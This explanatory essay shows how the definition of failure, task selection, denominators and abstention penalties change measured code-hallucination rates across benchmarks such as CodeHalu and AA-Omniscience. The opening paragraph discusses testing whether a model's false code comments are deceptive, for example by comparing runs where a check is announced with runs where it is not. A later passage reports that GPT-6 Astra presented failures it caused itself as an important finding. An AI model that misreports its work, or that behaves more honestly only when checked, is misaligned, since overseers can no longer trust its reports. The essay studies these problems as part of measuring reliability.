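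Researchers could test for deception more directly by asking a model which data structure its own LinkedQueue uses, with the telltale names and comments removed. If the model can't identify it, its original comments were probably a mistake. If it answers "a Python list", it can at least identify the structure, and researchers could then look for signs of that answer in its internal state or written reasoning from when it wrote the false comment. They could also tell the model in some runs that a tool will check the data structure, and in others that nobody will check it. Fewer false labels in the checked runs would be consistent with deception, but also with the model working more carefully when told about a check. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to see whether the code improved as well, or only the claims about it.

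## How the definition changes the measured reliability

Researchers can count false labels like LinkedQueue's without knowing whether a model was deceptive. But they first have to decide which failures to count, which tasks to set, what to divide the count by, and how to treat a model that declines to answer. Each decision can change which of two models looks more reliable.

### One benchmark, several winners

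CodeHalu makes a good worked example because Tian and colleagues published a separate rate for each type of fault. They tested 17 models from 2024 and earlier on Python problems. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are history, but the arithmetic works the same way for current ones. Four of the models did as follows:

| Model | Failed imports | All naming faults | Wrong logic | All types |
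|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.57% | 19.97% | 85.76% | 33.04% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.00% | 8.63% | 78.39% | 33.67% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.75% | 6.69% | 100.00% | 41.00% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.00% | 37.02% | 97.18% | 61.53% |

GPT-4's measured hallucination rate depends on which errors are counted. Counting only failed imports, which are attempts to load a module that doesn't exist or that the program can't load, gives a rate of about 0.6% (3 of 530 samples). Counting departures from the required logic gives about 86% (2,095 of 2,443). The two rates come from different sets of samples.

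The definition also changes how the models rank. GPT-4 had the best average of the 17 models but came twelfth on failed imports, behind Gemma, which had the worst average. Gemma's programs contained no failed imports, but they broke down into repetition or gibberish on all 1,169 samples meant to test for that. Claude 3 Haiku did better than GPT-4 on naming faults but worse overall.

Even the narrow definition can be applied in different ways. GPT-4 had 370 naming faults, only 3 of them failed imports. Most studies of package hallucination would have counted at most those 3, while a researcher counting every name that refers to nothing would have found far more.

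The last column also depends on the weight given to each type. Tian and colleagues pooled all 8,883 samples, and 41% of those test for logic faults, although logic accounts for only 25% of the tasks. If each of their eight subtypes counted equally, GPT-4's average would be 20% instead of 33%. LLaMA-2 7B and Gemini 1.0 would change places, going from 49.4% and 49.6% in the pooled results to 41% and 35%.

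### Which tasks go into the test

These rates are far higher than a programmer would have seen in ordinary use, because Tian and colleagues picked tasks that models often failed. They ran the models on problems from the APPS benchmark and recorded the most common faults on each sample. They then kept the samples on which a given fault occurred more often than a threshold, which they set partly based on the cost of running the models.

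Suppose a model fails 100 of 1,000 tasks. If a benchmark keeps only 150 tasks that models often fail, and this model failed 90 of those, its measured failure rate is 60% instead of 10%. The selection can also favor models whose mistakes are unusual, because the benchmark is unlikely to keep a task that only one model fails.

Hard tasks are useful for comparing models, because a task that every model gets right doesn't show which is better. But removing easy tasks lowers scores without any model getting worse, so someone comparing old and new scores could mistake the drop for a decline. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, removed questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that most models score lower on the new version for this reason.

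A model's rank also depends on the subject tested. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) compares two models on an index Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis found a similar split in a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks that model first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but calls it bad at software engineering. In both cases, the overall rank is a poor guide for a developer choosing a coding model.

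### What to divide by

The formulas in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) show how much measured reliability depends on the denominator, though most of the benchmark is not about code. It has 6,000 short factual questions in six fields, one of them software engineering. One question asks which type of error JavaScript throws when a program uses the `delete` operator on `super.prop`. The models have no tools and are told to answer only if confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

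Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of responses in those four groups, in that order. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as

*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Correct answers do not appear in the denominator. The rate therefore measures how often a model gave a wrong answer on the questions it did not get right, and not how often its answers were wrong. The results from the 2025 paper look quite different with other denominators:

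| Model | Correct | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |

*The fourth column is the official hallucination rate. Some figures are calculated from the published scores.*

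Claude 4.5 Haiku looks by far the most reliable on the official rate and the least reliable in the last column. It could answer few of the questions correctly and usually declined the others, which keeps its official rate low. But when it did answer, it was wrong more often than GPT-5. The official rate is the better guide to whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly, while the last column is more useful for judging an answer the model has already given.

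A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, confuses these denominators. It defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. With the correct formula, the model was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. That matches its reported net score of 13, which is roughly 54 minus 40.

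For code, researchers must also choose the unit to count, such as individual claims or whole reports. Suppose an agent's report contains 20 claims, each with a 1% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, about 18% of such reports contain at least one false claim. The same model therefore looks much more reliable when researchers count claims than when they count reports. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, uses the stricter unit, the whole document. According to Artificial Analysis, a document that meets every grading criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

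### What declining to answer costs

A model can easily get a low hallucination rate by answering almost nothing. At one point MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis, at 1%. By the formula, it must have declined or partially answered nearly every question it did not get right.

Artificial Analysis therefore ranks models by a net score, which also gives credit for knowledge:

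100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining earns nothing. This scoring can still rank a model highly for declining. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth against the 36 models they tested, because only three scored above 0. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

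The size of the penalty determines when a model should guess. If a wrong answer loses *k* points and the model has a chance *q* of being right, answering scores *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) points on average. That is better than the zero points for not answering only if *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9, only when it is more than 90% sure.

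In results that predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, each of the three measures has a different leader. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, Fable 5.1 the best accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The formulas allow a fuller comparison of the first two:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
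| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

*Carbon's first three figures and Fable's second to fourth are calculated from the published scores. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.*

Fable answered more questions correctly, but Carbon gave far fewer wrong answers. Carbon scores higher with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The two would tie at a penalty of about 0.54, and Fable would score higher below that. So on the same responses, anyone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer Fable.

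Different mistakes in code call for different penalties. Willison's argument amounts to setting a low penalty for an invented function that crashes on its first run and a high one for a silent error, such as wrong totals on invoices. Krycho could accept both penalties and still take an invented function as a sign that silent errors are more likely.

Declining is also harder to define when a model writes code. *Refusing the Impossible* counts a response as a hallucination even if the model warns about the problem before writing the code. If such warnings counted as declining, its 54% rate of ungrounded code on impossible requests would fall to roughly 44%. A developer who reads the warning might prefer the lower figure, but the warning would have no effect on an automatic system that installs the package without reading anything.

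### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Gao and colleagues note that some studies consider hallucinations an inherent byproduct of how models generate output. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue for this mathematically in *Hallucination Is Inevitable*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. The two papers appear to contradict each other because they define hallucination differently.

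Xu and colleagues define the ground truth as a function that a program could compute and that gives the one right answer to every question. A model hallucinates if its output differs from this function on any question. Their proof uses diagonalization. A simplified version assumes that a program can list all possible models and that every model always gives an answer. The models and the questions each have numbers, starting from 1. The right answer to question *n* is the first whole number that none of models 1 to *n* gives to it.

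A program can compute this function by running the first *n* models and picking a number that none of them gave. Model 500, for example, is wrong on question 500 and every later question. The same holds for each model on the list, starting at the question with its own number, so every model gives infinitely many wrong answers. More training doesn't help, because the better-trained model is also on the list.

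Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, so answering "I don't know" doesn't count as one. They describe a simple system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, this system never hallucinates. They think real models keep hallucinating largely because of how people test them. Jackson and colleagues, who designed AA-Omniscience with this argument in mind, agree that most benchmarks reward guessing over declining to answer.

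The database system hallucinates on nearly every question under the first definition, since "I don't know" is not the right answer to what the capital of France is, but it never hallucinates under the second. These conclusions don't refute each other, because they follow from different definitions. Xu and colleagues' construction would no longer work if "I don't know" were always acceptable, because a model that always declined to answer could never be wrong. If "I don't know" were always a hallucination, Kalai and colleagues' system would no longer be a counterexample.

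Neither argument gives an error rate for ordinary programming. Xu and colleagues show that no model can be right about every computable function, but their proof uses a function constructed only so that every model on a list gets it wrong, which has little to do with whether a Python package exists. Kalai and colleagues' database system would be of little use to programmers, who usually ask for programs that nobody has written before. A useful coding model has to attempt those programs and judge whether it has succeeded. Only measurement can show how many good programs it would have to withhold to avoid delivering bad ones.

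### Benchmarks and real work

Measured reliability depends as much on the standard for success as on the definition of failure. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026. The tasks came from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. People graded the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee.

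Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. They count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the models' work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment.

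GPT-6 Astra made an error similar to the claim mismatches in agents' reports. It ran a small experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

A month later Epoch tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compares the two that led Epoch's benchmark index, where they were roughly tied. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. The two leaders could therefore be called equally good based on the index, clearly different based on the average grade, or inadequate based on the number of acceptable results.

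A large improvement in the average can produce very few acceptable results. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |

*All figures are illustrative.*

Going from 65% to 82% removes about half of the faults, which helps someone who will correct the rest by hand but hardly matters to someone who wants to use the work unchecked. The same arithmetic implies that acceptable work could become common quite suddenly. In an early case, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Without that task, the average no longer includes one of the models' successes.

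In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) cover both tasks that a program can check and tasks that need judgment. They measure progress by time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

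This progress is very fast however hallucination is defined, but a time horizon doesn't measure the error rate in a developer's own work. By definition, the model still fails about half the tasks of that length, and the measure counts a failure the same way whether the model's output reports it as a failure or as a success.

METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such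 tasks to remain hard to establish.

A model can make real gains on tests and still score low on a stricter standard, such as whether a maintainer would approve its code.

### What to publish with a hallucination rate

Gao and colleagues find that researchers on code hallucination use measures as different as the share of programs that pass their tests and the share of library calls that are correct, and they see a need for unified evaluation protocols. Until researchers agree on one, a hallucination rate means little unless the report that gives it also states the following:

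- What counts as a hallucination, with examples of faults that do and don't. LinkedQueue and an off-by-one error would settle most of the doubtful cases.
- Where the tasks came from, how many were impossible, and whether anyone filtered them for difficulty. If so, readers need to know which models the researchers used to filter them.
- The exact model and its settings, the tools it had, and whether the researchers judged its first draft or its finished work.
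- The unit, such as a program, a package name or a single claim, and how the researchers combined results from different kinds of task.
- The numbers of correct, partly correct, wrong and declined responses, with the wrong ones sorted by kind. Claude 3 Haiku's rate of failed imports was about a third higher than GPT-4's, but the difference was 4 failures against 3.
- Who or what judged the responses, and how often that judge was wrong in each direction.

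With the counts, readers can apply their own definition. Suppose that researchers give an agent 500 randomly chosen requests from a company's records. It declines 20 and delivers 480 programs. Of these, 3 refer to something that doesn't exist, 24 others have a false comment or summary, and 90 more give wrong results:

| What the reader counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names in the code | 3 / 480 | 0.6% |
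| Invented names and false statements | 27 / 480 | 5.6% |
| Any failure in a delivered program | 117 / 480 | 24.4% |
| Any request without a sound program | 137 / 500 | 27.4% |

*All figures are illustrative.*
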